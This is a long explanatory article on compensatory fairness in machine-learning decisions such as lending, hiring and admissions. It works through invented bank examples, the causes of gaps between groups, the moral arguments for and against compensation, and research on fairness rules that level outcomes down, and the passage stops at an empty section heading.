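# Compensatory fairness in machine learning: whether models should correct social inequality, and what happens when they do

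## What it means for a model to compensate for disadvantage

Compensatory fairness is the idea that an automated decision system should offset disadvantages people already face. Banks, employers and universities use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. These models find patterns in past records and apply them to new cases. Members of a group that past discrimination held back often score lower, so an institution that follows the scores rejects them more often. A system that compensates gives them more favourable decisions than they would get from the unadjusted predictions, for instance by accepting a lower credit score. Legal scholars call this "algorithmic affirmative action" in the United States and "algorithmic positive action" in the European Union. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) object that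 these labels often misdescribe what the adjustment does, and much of the debate about compensatory fairness depends on whether they are right.

### From data to decision

A lender has records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income and payment history, and a label for whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A model trained on these records takes a new applicant's features and returns a probability, say 90%, that the applicant will repay.

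A prediction alone does nothing to the applicant. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) argue in *What Is Fairness?* that a model therefore cannot be unfair by itself, because fairness concerns how people treat people, and a prediction is not yet a treatment. The treatment comes with the decision rule, which in lending is usually a threshold. The bank lends to everyone whose probability of repaying (or credit score, which stands in for it) is above a cut-off and refuses everyone below it. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the loan.

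Take a bank with 100 applicants from group A, the disadvantaged group, and 100 from group B. The model sorts them into three bands, with these invented numbers:

| Probability of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 50 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 50 | 30 |
| Would repay, if all got loans | 44 | 60 |

### Three rules, the same applicants

The unconstrained policy is the decision rule that best serves the institution's own goal, with no fairness requirement. For a bank the goal is profit. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, imagine a bank that makes $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, and those stakes will do here. The bank lends to an applicant with repayment probability *p* whenever it expects to gain:

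300*p* − 700(1 − *p*) > 0

That works out to *p* above 70%. So the bank lends only to the top band, 30 people in group A and 50 in group B, and expects to make $16,000.

Demographic parity requires all groups to have the same selection rate:

Pr(loan | group A) = Pr(loan | group B)

The bank can comply by cutting group B to 30 loans or by raising group A to 50. Each top-band loan earns $200 on average and each middle-band loan loses $100, so raising A is cheaper. The bank therefore lends to all 20 of A's middle-band applicants and still refuses the 20 people in group B who are just as likely to repay.

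The condition restricts only the totals, however. A careless bank could satisfy it by choosing well in group B and picking 50 people from group A at random, 28 of whom would default on average. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise this objection to demographic parity and propose equal opportunity instead. Under equal opportunity, people who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group:

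Pr(loan | would repay, group A) = Pr(loan | would repay, group B)

Statisticians call this quantity the true positive rate. Under the unconstrained policy, the bank lends to 45 of the 60 people in group B who would repay, or 75%, but only 27 of the 44 in group A, or 61%. To bring group A up to 75%, the bank needs to reach six more repayers, which means making ten more loans in the middle band. The 20 applicants in that band look identical to the model, so the bank has to draw ten of them by lot. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) allows for this by defining a threshold policy as one that selects everyone above the cut-off, nobody below it, and some fraction of those exactly on it.

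| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | A's repayers reached | B's repayers reached | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 30 | 50 | 61% | 75% | $16,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 40 | 50 | 75% | 75% | $15,000 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 89% | 75% | $14,000 |

Under demographic parity, people in group B who would repay now have the worse chance of a loan. Hardt and colleagues found the same reversal in real data, a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it markedly harder to qualify than others did under profit-maximising thresholds, but easier under demographic parity. Equal opportunity again fell in between, keeping 92.8% of the maximum profit, against 69.8% for demographic parity. The made-up bank above loses a smaller share of its profit than lenders would in this sample.

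### Why the groups differ

The reasoning so far uses the probabilities as given. Whether that is right depends on what caused the gap between the groups.

One possibility is mismeasurement, where the scores or labels understate the group's true ability. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) retell a lending case from Reuben Binns in which women's credit histories look worse than men's. Lenders may have let men pay late without marking it against them, so women who repaid equally reliably ended up with worse records. Features can also mislead. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of an employer who judges job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

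Suppose something like this happened to the 20 middle-band applicants in group A, and their true repayment rate is 90%. The bank lends to them under demographic parity. Eighteen repay and two default, so the bank makes $4,000 on loans it expected to lose $2,000 on. Demographic parity has corrected an error without giving anyone a preference, because the bank has chosen the same 50 people it would have chosen with accurate scores and no fairness rule.

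Binns's case can also be read as one where the records are accurate and the gap is real, because women are more often single parents, which makes a loan harder to repay. Hertweck and colleagues call the source of such a gap "life's bias", meaning that people with the same potential at birth end up with different abilities because of factors such as schools and family money. If the gap in the example is real, the adjustment compensates for it. The same 20 people get loans, but twelve repay and eight default, and the bank loses $2,000. The bank has also chosen them over 20 people in group B who were just as likely to repay.

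*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists two motives for demographic parity. Someone may want equal selection rates because they distrust the recorded outcomes, or because they trust the outcomes but think the gap between groups is unfair. The formula is the same in both cases, so people can easily defend a rule for one reason while using it for the other.

Biased past decisions are a third cause. Many institutions have no clean record of who succeeded, so they train the model on their own staff's decisions. Weerts and colleagues describe recruiters who are slower to see ambition or self-confidence in a woman. A model trained to predict who got hired will reproduce that habit. This is strictly a kind of mismeasurement, but it deserves separate treatment because the error is in the label developers use to check the model. Say the bank trains on its loan officers' approvals, and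 the officers used to approve 30 people in group A and 50 in group B. A model that copies them perfectly keeps the gap of 20 loans, yet its error rate is zero. It also satisfies equal opportunity, since everyone the label marks as creditworthy gets a loan in both groups.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers switched some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and retrained their models. This sharply shifted the group's true positive rate and harmed fairness much more than removing members of the group from the training data did. Even with weak label noise, models trained without the group were fairer than models trained with its faulty labels.

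Can a bank undo such errors by moving a threshold? Sometimes, and there is a neat reason why. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) considers a model of label bias in which

recorded probability = (1 − ε₁ − ε₀) × true probability + ε₀

where ε₁ is the share of a group's real successes that the data show as failures, and ε₀ the share of failures that the data show as successes. If lenders wrongly logged a third of a group's repayments as defaults and made no other mistakes, a true 90% would appear as 60% and a true 60% as 40%. Everyone in the group drops, but nobody changes places. A lower cut-off for that group therefore picks out the right people.

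Finding the right cut-off is harder. In the lending simulations of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), demographic parity removed every disparity between the groups when the bias in the labels was a uniform shift. When the bias was less regular, demographic parity equalised the selection rates but did little else. The other fairness constraints failed whatever form the bias took, because they relied on the faulty label.

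Demographic parity also treats the whole gap as an error, but in practice the gap has mixed causes. Weerts and colleagues point out that prejudiced measurement and real inequality tend to occur together. If ten of A's middle-band applicants are underrated and the other ten are not, the 20 extra loans correct ten mistakes and compensate for ten real differences, and the bank cannot tell which loans do which.

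Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds in which loan applicants are scored. In the first, the best available score combines a relevant feature, such as financial activity, with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second, the score is just the applicant's wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups. Most people would object more to the first score. Yet outcomes, group memberships and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds, so no test that uses only those three can tell the worlds apart, however much data it has.

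Evidence from outside the dataset can settle the matter. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses past healthcare costs to measure need. Studies showing that some groups have poorer access to care would count against the measure, while a close match between costs and patients' chronic conditions would support it. Where no such evidence exists, people disagree about what to do by default. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) considers demographic parity justified where historic data are probably prejudiced and there is no agreed ground truth, and gives hiring and lending as examples. That seems reasonable when the labels are human judgements, but less persuasive for loan repayment, where the record may be biased but still reflects something the borrower did.

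### Preserving a gap or transforming it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort fairness measures by how they handle gaps between groups already in the data. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a perfect classifier, one that predicts every label without error, always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if such a classifier might not. They use "bias" to mean any systematic tendency to decide in favour of one group over another, whatever the reason, so it covers accurate records of a real gap as well as prejudice.

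Equal opportunity is bias preserving. A bank with perfect foresight would lend to the 44 people in group A and the 60 in group B who will repay, and this satisfies equal opportunity because it approves 100% of the repayers in each group. Demographic parity is bias transforming, because the same loans violate it. To comply, the bank must either lend to 16 people in group A who it knows will default or refuse 16 people in group B who would have repaid. If it gains $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, it would refuse the 16 in group B. The unconstrained policy is not a fairness measure, so it belongs to neither category, though it passes on any gap in the labels. Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of 20 measures from a 2018 review as bias preserving.

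The name can mislead, because equal opportunity did move ten loans to group A in the example. It moved them because the model was bad at identifying which members of A would repay. Those loans compensate for the model's uncertainty, and better prediction would make them unnecessary. Demographic parity compensates for the gap itself, which better prediction would not change. According to *Privilege Scores* (2025), bias-preserving methods, unlike bias-transforming ones, treat the status quo as a neutral starting point.

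Wachter and colleagues prefer the transforming kind because they read European law as aiming to change unequal conditions as well as stop new discrimination. But they warn that a lender who applies demographic parity blindly may give loans to people who cannot repay them, and so push more of the disadvantaged group into bankruptcy.

Their preference is about whether a model should compensate for a real gap at all, which is a moral dispute over who owes what to people whom past injustice has left worse off. Settling that dispute would not show whether compensation helps the people it is meant for, which is the subject of their warning. Eight of the 20 extra borrowers in the example default if the gap is real, and Liu and colleagues proved that under some conditions both demographic parity and equal opportunity lower the disadvantaged group's average credit score.

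## The moral arguments for and against compensation

Suppose the bank's records are accurate and the 20 applicants in group A's middle band each have a 60% chance of repaying. People who agree on every number in the example can still disagree about whether the bank should lend to these applicants anyway, because they disagree about what lending decisions are for and what people owe for past injustices they took no part in. Most of the debate is between four positions.

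### Accurate prediction, with help from elsewhere

Some people hold that a model should predict as accurately as possible and that a bank using it should act on those predictions. They think governments should deal with inequality through taxes, schools and other public policy.

Part of their case concerns what makes a score fair, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two versions of it. The philosopher Brian Hedden accepts only one statistical condition as necessary for fairness: in every group, 60% of the people given a score of 60% should repay. Otherwise the same score would mean different things for different groups. Benjamin Eva argues that average scores should differ between groups just as actual repayment rates do, because it seems unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. Not everyone shares that intuition. Airports screen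 everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk, and many people would find it less fair to search only the riskier passengers.

Both conditions apply to scores and leave open how they are used in decisions. A bank could keep perfectly accurate scores and still accept lower ones from group A. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, cites researchers who recommend this to institutions that care about the make-up of the people they select. So anyone defending the unconstrained policy also needs a reason to think that help works better outside these decisions.

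Eidelson, a Harvard law professor who does not hold this view himself, supplies one. An employer might do more for the worst-off by hiring whoever suits it best and giving the worst-off the money it saves, since they rarely come close enough to qualifying to benefit from easier hiring rules. Similarly, in the bank example, demographic parity costs the bank $2,000, all of it spent on the middle band, while the 50 people in group A with a 10% chance of repaying get nothing. But $2,000 shared among those 50 is only $40 each, and a loan that someone manages to repay may be worth far more than that. The transfer may also never happen, and if the bank follows its scores and keeps the money, group A is no better off.

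### Correcting the measurement

Another position is that adjustments are acceptable only if they make decisions more accurate. On this view, the bank should lend to the 20 applicants if their true repayment rate is 90%, but not if it is 60%. Adjustments for accuracy are the easiest to defend because they give nobody a preference.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) gives policing as an example of what this position would correct. Police who watch one group more closely arrest more of its members, so arrest records exaggerate the group's share of crime. Developers can sometimes avoid such errors by choosing other data. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arrests for violent crime are probably less affected by biased policing than arrests in general.

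Often, however, there is nothing better to measure. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish the "construct space", the qualities a decision-maker would like to know about, from the "observed space", what the records show. Nobody can see the construct space, so anyone who uses the records has to assume how the two are related.

One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the records are essentially right. Formally, there is a mapping *f* from the construct space to the observed space with very little distortion:

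ρ_f ≤ ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01

The other assumption is "we're all equal", which means the groups are the same in the construct space. Any gap between them in the records must then come from how the records were made. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) simplifies both assumptions by dropping the ε, and gives an example from criminal justice. If police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, its members may look more likely to reoffend even when they are not, and a court that trusts the records will tend to give them longer sentences.

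Each assumption leads to a different rule. A bank that trusts its records should treat people with the same score alike, so it refuses everyone in the middle band in both groups. If the bank instead assumes the groups are equal, but one has 30 people in the top band and the other has 50, it should treat the difference as an error and use demographic parity to correct it.

The bank may have no way to check which assumption is true, but it does not need to be certain. Lending to the 20 applicants earns $4,000 if the records underrate them and loses $2,000 if the records are right. With *q* as the probability that the records underrate them, lending pays when

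4,000*q* − 2,000(1 − *q*) > 0

which means *q* above one third. So even a bank that cares only about profit should make these loans if it thinks its records are probably right but has serious doubts. The calculation leaves out the borrowers who default, who may have more to lose than the bank does.

People sometimes defend the equality assumption even though they accept that the groups differ today. They attribute the difference to circumstances outside the applicants' control, such as the local school, and conclude that the bank should treat the groups as if they were equal. That may be right, but it is an argument for redress, and the bank will lose money on the loans.

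### Redressing past injustice

Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, points out in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2023) that accurate records can also reflect injustice, and that better data cannot fix this.

Hellman argues that decisions based on such data can compound the original injustice. Someone compounds an injustice when they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off. They then share responsibility for the extra harm. Hellman considers this a reason against the decision, though other reasons can outweigh it.

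She illustrates the idea with invented cases. Amy's partner abused her, and a life insurer charges her more because abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year. Aliyah went to a badly funded school, and an employer turns her down because she lacks the skills it wants. The employer is less to blame for this than the state, and the employer does not care why she lacks the skills. But it chose its hiring criteria, and it cannot ignore that some applicants lack skills because of injustice. Darnell earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him, so a lender that relies on income would refuse him a mortgage. The lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but these may carry the same injustice into the decision.

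The idea predates machine learning. Hellman's *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) draws it from a 1969 case in which a US appeals court barred a seniority system that kept African-American workers out of better-paid jobs. In a talk covered in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, Hellman said that big data changes the scope of the problem.

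Eidelson doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. In his view, Amy's case troubles us partly because she is already badly off, and partly because the insurer seems to accept domestic abuse as one more actuarial variable. He then describes a case without the second feature. A state grants prisoners early release if a personality test shows a low propensity for violence, and one man fails because childhood abuse shaped his personality. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

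If Eidelson is right, the argument applies to Amy's case but not to most algorithmic prediction, since employment history would predict job performance even in a just society. Hellman replied that she still sees a distinct wrong, and that their intuitions may simply differ on this point. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen sides partly with Eidelson, arguing that the duty not to compound injustice gets some of its appeal from a different duty of proportionality.

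Even at its strongest, Hellman's principle gives the bank only a reason to discount a bad record that injustice caused, which she distinguishes from any duty to compensate victims. Davis, Williams and Yang go further in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They reject fairness as a goal because treating everyone the same assumes that society already gives people equal chances, an assumption they call "algorithmic idealism". A reparative system would instead direct resources to people society has systematically deprived of them, taking account of how race, gender, class and other traits combine.

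Davis and colleagues give the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on ten years of its own employment data, most of it about men. The tool was not supposed to consider gender, but it marked down applicants who had attended women's colleges, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. A reparative version would use gender openly and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. In criminal justice, Davis and colleagues suggest that courts could require a higher risk score before classing a Black defendant as likely to reoffend. If a reparative system proves unworkable, they would rather institutions did not use machine learning at all.

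These examples are a weaker test of their position than they seem. Amazon's data recorded whom a male-dominated company had employed, and arrest records partly reflect where police patrol, so someone who wanted only to correct mismeasurement could support much of what Davis and colleagues propose.

Mortgages are a better test, because a small down payment is a fact about the applicant. *Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022) first asks how far injustice explains why Black applicants have less money to put down. In the late 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded neighbourhoods by lending risk and gave the lowest grade, D, to areas where many Black people and immigrants lived. The researchers compared D-graded areas with others within 15 kilometres, weighting the data so that the two groups resembled each other in 1940. Homes in the D-graded areas were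 worth less throughout the period to 2016. Home ownership among non-White people rose after Congress banned housing discrimination in 1968, but it rose most in the D-graded areas. The researchers acknowledge that differences missing from the old records could account for some of these results.

They then estimate the cost of reversing present-day refusals. Using US mortgage applications from 2020, they trained a model to predict who gets a loan at a prime interest rate, without data on race or gender. For each Black applicant predicted not to get one, they calculated how much a government would have to contribute to the down payment, or to monthly debt payments, to change the prediction. For example, someone who wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home would need $5,000 if the model predicted approval only for loans of at most 80% of the price.

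| | Conventional loans | Federally insured loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants refused a prime loan by the model | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Refusals that aid could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Total down-payment aid | $891 million | Would not help |
| Average down-payment aid | $41,256 | Would not help |
| Total debt support per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Average debt support per month | $205 | $578 |

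Dividing the totals for conventional loans by the averages gives about 21,600 people who need a down payment and about 17,500 who need help with debt. Together these groups account for nearly all the reversible refusals, so most applicants apparently need one kind of help or the other.

So and colleagues also assess a real programme in Evanston, a city near Chicago, which offers $25,000 for housing costs to Black people who lived there between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors did. In the surrounding county, that sum would reverse only 500 of 1,843 refusals of conventional loans if applicants used it as a down payment, but 1,513 of 2,266 refusals of federally insured loans if they spent it on two years of debt payments. These figures are rough because the data contain no credit scores and every lender has its own model.

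Under this proposal, the bank keeps its rule and the government pays toward larger down payments, so people who want accurate prediction and public remedies could also support it. If a larger down payment itself makes default less likely, the proposal is also safer for borrowers than a lower cut-off, which gives them the loan without improving their finances.

### Judging a rule by its effects

The remaining position is that a rule should be judged by how it affects people's lives, and that equal selection rates have no value of their own. The bank in the example could achieve demographic parity by cutting group B's loans to 30. This is called levelling down. It harms group B without helping group A, so on this view there is nothing good about it.

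Gaps between groups can still matter because of their effects on people. Eidelson uses the term "patterned inequality" for inequality that follows a visible trait such as race, and argues that it does more damage than an equal amount of inequality spread at random. Employers start using the trait to guess people's skills. People who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire those skills, which confirms the employers' belief. Where disadvantaged people also live near one another and share the same social networks, each person's setback deprives others of contacts and opportunities. Stigma makes the rest of society more willing to accept the resulting inequality as normal. Eidelson illustrates this by contrasting the American response to crack in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

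Accurate prediction tends to preserve such a pattern. An employer who knew which candidates would perform best would still choose few from the disadvantaged group, because disadvantage holds people back. An employer relying on actual predictions would choose even fewer, because members of the group who would succeed have less in common with other successful people and so look less promising than they are. For the same reason, the example bank's unconstrained policy reached a smaller share of repayers in group A than in group B.

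Eidelson's case for intervening would be just as strong if the same pattern had arisen without any wrongdoing, but it does depend on the results of intervening. Like Wachter and colleagues, he acknowledges that easier credit can hurt the people it is meant to help. If it did, a bank's stricter criteria might be better, even though they leave a wider gap in lending.

The case for compensation also depends on what a decision leads to. Wrongly labelling someone high-risk harms them if it leads to jail but may help them if it leads to support services, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Robert Long concludes that groups should have different cut-offs when the same mistake harms one group more than another. In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) propose that decision-makers state their ethical goal, choose a measure that fits it, and then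 model the rule's long-term effects. They apply this approach to European efforts to get more women onto company boards.

This standard is demanding because it requires a forecast. But supporters of redress also need a forecast, since a loan that bankrupts the borrower does not redress an injustice.

### Objections and replies

Group membership is a crude guide to who is disadvantaged. Injustice has barely affected some people in group A, and some people in group B grew up poor. Eidelson accepts this but replies that the aim is to break up the pattern of inequality between the groups. Someone in group B who is just as badly off may deserve help equally, but helping them would not serve that aim. This reply doesn't help those who want to repair past wrongs, because they need to reach the people who suffered them. Evanston's rule about residence between 1919 and 1968 is one way to identify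 those people more closely.

Hiding group membership from the model can make the problem worse. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), describe a test on real applications to a graduate programme in computer science. Researchers required an algorithm to admit men and women at equal rates but did not let it consider gender directly. It favoured applicants to subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down applicants to male-dominated subfields such as machine learning, including the women who applied to them.

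A second objection is that compensation harms innocent people. In the bank example it doesn't, at least directly, because the 20 people in group B's middle band would have been refused under the unconstrained policy too, and the $2,000 comes out of the bank's profits. But at a university with a fixed number of places, each extra place for group A is one fewer for group B. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia objected in 1995 to the idea of "a creditor or a debtor race". Eidelson answers that his argument rests on the harm patterned inequality does now, so it holds nobody responsible for what their ancestors did. This answers the objection about inherited guilt, but someone still loses a place. Eidelson also uses "merit" to mean only the attributes that serve an institution's purpose, which suggests that a high score gives an applicant no claim to a place apart from that purpose. An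 applicant who spent years preparing to meet the published criteria could reasonably disagree. Public funding of the kind So and colleagues propose would at least spread the cost.

Even if somebody owes group A repair, it may not be the bank. Eidelson compares the bank to a company that opens shops wherever it sees unmet demand, even next to a competitor struggling after a robbery. He says that holding back would be charity, to which the competitor has no right. Hellman would say that a lender or employer is more involved than that company, because it uses the effects of injustice as its reason for rejecting someone. Davis and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a culprit, since structural harm has too many contributors for a court to trace. That explains why there may be nobody to sue, but not why this particular bank should pay. For redlining, the federal government is a more obvious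 candidate, because its agencies graded the neighbourhoods and denied them mortgage insurance.

Critics of the unconstrained policy object that refusing to compensate is also a choice. Davis and colleagues argue that automation leaves "no neutral option" because any way of distributing resources will reduce, increase or preserve inequality. They add that automated decisions are especially likely to entrench it because they look objective and are hard to undo. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, go further and call reliance on algorithmic systems procedurally unjust where the background injustice is structural.

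The objection succeeds against anyone who defends the unconstrained policy as neutral. It has less force against those who think the policy is the best available choice, provided they can show that other help is coming. Removing the model does not make an institution neutral either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the researcher Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation by demanding cash it had not called for when the defendant was Black.

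### Why an ideal of equality is not enough

People who share the same ideal of a just society can recommend conflicting policies for reaching it. Two people might agree that in a just society, race would make no difference to anyone's chances. One might conclude that universities today should stop considering race, and the other that they should admit every group at the same rate.

Fazelpour and Lipton see this as a general weakness of research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers typically pick an equality they would expect in a fair world, measure how far a model departs from it, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. Political philosophers call this reasoning ideal theory. In non-ideal theory, they start from an actual injustice and ask what causes it, what would reduce it, and whose job that is.

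The cause of a statistical gap matters, and the same gap can have very different causes. In American higher education, Asian students are over-represented compared with white students, and white students compared with Black students. Asian students are ahead despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are behind because of discrimination. Both gaps violate demographic parity, and a formula that compares only admission rates will treat them the same way.

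An ideal of equality also gives no guidance when its parts conflict. When the example bank equalized the two groups' overall selection rates, it created a gap between their rates among applicants who would repay. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that such conflicts are usually unavoidable when groups differ to begin with. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude from these proofs that a bank controls only its own decisions, which cannot undo everything that made its applicants unequal. That is more modest than the conclusion some people draw, that fairness is impossible.

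The bank can find out why the gap exists and choose a response to match. If lenders recorded late payments unevenly, it can correct the records. If applicants lack savings, a public grant may help more than a lower cut-off. If they are likely to lose their jobs, easier credit could leave them with debt they cannot repay. Few fairness methods include such a check, according to Fazelpour and Lipton.

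## When a fairness rule makes people worse off at once

An optimiser that has to close a gap between groups will do so in whatever way worsens its objective least. That may give the disadvantaged group nothing, or even take something from it, before any borrower has had time to repay or default.

### Closing the gap from above

Suppose the example bank trains its model for accuracy, as developers usually do, instead of profit. The model now approves anyone more likely to repay than not. That covers the top and middle bands, which contain 50 people in group A and 70 in group B. Demographic parity requires the bank to close this gap of 20.

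The lender could refuse the 20 middle-band people in group B. Approving them is right in 12 cases and refusing them is right in 8, so the lender would make four fewer correct decisions. Or it could approve 20 more people in group A, but the only ones left have a 10% chance of repaying. Refusing them is right in 18 cases and approving them is right in 2, so the lender would make 16 fewer correct decisions.

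| Policy | Loans to A | Loans to B | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 50 | 70 | 168 |
| Parity by cutting B | 50 | 50 | 164 |
| Parity by raising A | 70 | 70 | 152 |

The optimiser therefore cuts lending to group B. Twelve people who would have repaid lose their loans, while lending to group A stays the same. This is a pure case of levelling down. When the same bank maximised profit, demographic parity led it to increase lending to A instead, because that was cheaper. The fairness rule was the same in both cases, so the bank's objective determined who bore the loss.

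In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell trace levelling down to the combination of parity and accuracy as goals. Parity constrains only the difference between two groups' rates, so approving nobody satisfies it as well as approving everybody. The rates are then chosen to keep accuracy high, which favours changing the decisions the model is least sure about. Most datasets have uncertain cases near the cut-off in both groups, so the solution that loses the least accuracy usually raises one group's rate a little and lowers the other's a little. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that this is optimal when a model's probabilities are accurate for every group.

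Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a medical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Developers can flag more Black patients as high-risk until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient. Scarcity forces some applicants to lose out when a university has limited places, but it forces a loss on patients here only if the hospital can scan a limited number of people.

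To test whether ordinary software does this, they ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit, on a standard dataset of Americans' incomes. They enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, one at a time. Each time, the software raised the relevant rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off one. The first two rules made men worse off, and the third made women worse off. A method from IBM's toolkit produced the same pattern.

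The researchers acknowledge that these runs do not show the losses were avoidable. One group gained, and perhaps it could not have gained as much at the same accuracy without those losses. They also cite clearer evidence of harm from an image recognition study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. None of the methods involved measuring error rates on data kept out of training, so the models had probably just got worse. Developers can easily miss this because they tend to report only the gap between groups, which can shrink whoever gains or loses.

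### Stricter rules that help nobody

Developers rarely demand perfect equality and instead set a tolerance for differences between groups. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) proves that a smaller tolerance is not always better for the disadvantaged group. The paper measures a group's welfare by its selection rate, the share of its members who get the favourable decision.

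Their model is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary through the data and scores people by how far they are from it. Anyone with a positive score gets approved. Limits on selection rates themselves are hard to optimise, so Hu and Chen use a popular stand-in:

| (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ | ≤ ε

Here *n* is the number of people, *sᵢ* is a person's score, *zᵢ* is 1 or 0 depending on their group, *z̄* is the average of *zᵢ*, and ε is the tolerance. The left side works out to the gap between the groups' average scores, multiplied by a constant. But average scores can move closer together while approvals stay the same or fall. Some invented scores show how:

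| | Scores in A | Scores in B | Gap in averages | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rule | 1, −2, −5 | 6, 1, −1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Stricter rule | −1, −1, −1 | 5, −1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The gap has halved, yet each group has lost an approval.

Hu and Chen show that tightening the fairness rule by a small enough amount shifts the decision boundary without changing anyone's decision. The institution's model then fits the data worse, and neither group gains. At certain tolerances someone crosses the boundary, and the result can be worse for both groups and the institution. On the same income data that Mittelstadt and colleagues used, the selection rates of men and women rose and fell irregularly as the tolerance changed, and some stricter settings were worse for everyone than looser ones.

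This finding is weaker than it may sound because Hu and Chen compare a stricter rule with a looser one. A setting that fails their test may still leave the disadvantaged group better off than it would be with no rule. The stand-in also causes part of the problem, although they argue that many others in use have the same flaw. They do establish that a developer cannot judge a rule by its tolerance alone and has to check each group's selection rate.

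### A regulator that measures the wrong benefit

Harm can occur even when the bank knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and the rule needs no stand-in. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) consider a regulator who requires a bank to give both groups the same average benefit. The regulator cannot observe what a loan is worth to each borrower, so it must assume a value. Assuming that every loan is worth the same gives demographic parity. Equal opportunity results from assuming that only loans to people who will repay have value, and scaling each group's total so that its maximum is 1.

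Suppose that borrowers in fact value all loans equally, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity. The researchers' example, scaled up here to 84 people per group, has these applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 100% |
| A | 56 | 0% |
| B | 56 | 75% |
| B | 28 | 25% |

The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. It makes 28 loans in group A and 56 in group B. All 28 repayers in group A get loans, but only 42 of the 49 in group B (86%) do, so by the regulator's measure group B needs help, even though group A is clearly the disadvantaged group.

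The bank could reach group B's other seven repayers by lending to the 28 people with a 25% chance of repaying, at an expected loss of 35. It would lose only 4 by refusing four reliable borrowers in group A, which would lower A's rate to match B's 86%. Group A then gets 24 loans instead of 28, and group B gets no more than before.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that the constraint never lowers the disadvantaged group's welfare if the regulator's measure and the borrowers' real preferences agree on which group is worse off under the unconstrained policy. The bank's profit from each group peaks at the level of benefit it would choose without the constraint. If it has to pick one level for both groups, the most profitable choice lies between the two peaks. That level is at or above the disadvantaged group's starting point, so everyone in that group who would have got a loan without the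 constraint still gets one.

The regulator's measure can therefore be fairly rough. If its estimate of each person's benefit is off by at most a factor of 1.2, it will identify the right group as long as one group's measured welfare is more than 1.44 (1.2 squared) times the other's.

This guarantee is compatible with Hu and Chen's result because the two models give the decision-maker different powers. Ben-Porat and colleagues' bank can set any rule it likes for each group and controls the measured benefit directly. Hu and Chen's institution has to draw a straight boundary and can influence selection rates only through average scores. The guarantee also allows levelling down, because it ensures only that the disadvantaged group will not lose. The accuracy-trained bank satisfied it by giving group A no extra loans. The proof also depends on a loan being worth having on average, which may not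 be true if defaults damage borrowers later.

### Causal definitions and the admissions lottery

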